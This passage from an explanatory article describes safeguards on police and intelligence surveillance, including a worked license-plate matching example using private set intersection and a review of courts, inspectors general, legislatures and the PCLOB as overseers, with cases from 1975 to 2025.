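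The method doesn't control what is on the lists, so a force that entered every plate in the country would learn the other force's whole list. In 2021 Apple planned to use a related technique to find known images of child abuse among photos that users uploaded. Critics warned that governments could make Apple look for political images too, and the company abandoned the plan in 2022.

### One search with all five safeguards

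Suppose two banks in distant towns are robbed two days apart, and detectives think the robbers used the same car. Cameras photographed 6,000 different license plates near the first bank and 4,000 near the second.

1. The cameras keep records for seven days, so both lists still exist. The records from a similar robbery three weeks earlier are gone.
2. The detective enters a warrant number. The software checks with the court that the warrant covers these two places and times, and would reject a request for the whole week.
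3. The two forces compare their lists by private set intersection and find five plates in common. The detective never sees the other 9,990.
4. The log records the detective's name, the warrant and the size of each list, and sends its latest code to the court.
5. One of the five drivers has a conviction for robbery. His messaging company can't read his encrypted messages, so the detective needs a warrant to seize and search his phone.

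At least four of the five drivers probably have nothing to do with the robberies, but police have far fewer drivers to look through than 9,995. The same steps would work equally well for identifying people who attended two union meetings. The software can confirm that a judge issued a warrant, but not whether the warrant was justified.

### The people who check

| Overseer | Main powers | Common weakness |
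|---|---|---|
| Courts | Refusing warrants, ordering agencies to stop | They often hear only the government's side |
| Inspectors general (watchdogs inside US agencies) | Reading internal files, questioning staff | They can recommend changes but not order them |
| Legislatures | Changing the law, cutting budgets, summoning officials | Few members see secret programmes, and officials may mislead them |
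| Data-protection authorities | Inspecting databases and, in Europe, ordering deletion | National security is often outside their powers |

The secret court that supervised the NSA's phone records programme stopped a serious violation in 2009. That January, government lawyers told the court that the NSA had been comparing new call records every day with an alert list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met the required standard of reasonable suspicion. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the safeguards had "never functioned effectively". In March he ordered the agency to get the court's approval for each number it searched, except in life-threatening emergencies. The restriction lasted until September.

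Walton's order worked, but the violations had gone on since the court first approved the programme in 2006, and he learned of them from the government itself. The NSA blamed misunderstandings, and nothing suggested that it had picked the numbers for political reasons.

In 1975, a Senate committee chaired by Frank Church exposed an NSA programme that had obtained copies of millions of international telegrams from three companies over three decades. The agency's director shut the programme down during the inquiry, and in 1978 Congress required warrants for most foreign intelligence wiretaps inside the United States. But legislators can't investigate programmes they don't know about. In March 2013, the director of national intelligence told a Senate hearing that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans, which the Snowden revelations contradicted three months later.

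A legislature can also override an oversight body's orders. In January 2022 the European Data Protection Supervisor ordered Europol, the EU's police agency, to delete data on people with no established link to crime. That June a new EU law let Europol keep much of it.

Overseers in the United States have become easier to remove. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general. That September, a judge ruled that he had broken the law, but did not order their reinstatement.

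In the same month as those dismissals, Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had investigated the phone records programme. This left Beth Williams as the only member. Without the three members needed for a quorum, the board can't open new investigations or issue official reports, although its staff can continue some work. In May 2025 Walton, the judge from the 2009 case, ruled that two of the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court put his decision on hold in July.

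The board had also lacked a quorum from early 2017 until late 2018, and it could never order an agency to stop anything. But its members could read classified files and tell the public whether a programme worked. A president who can dismiss members for unwelcome findings can prevent the board from reporting them.
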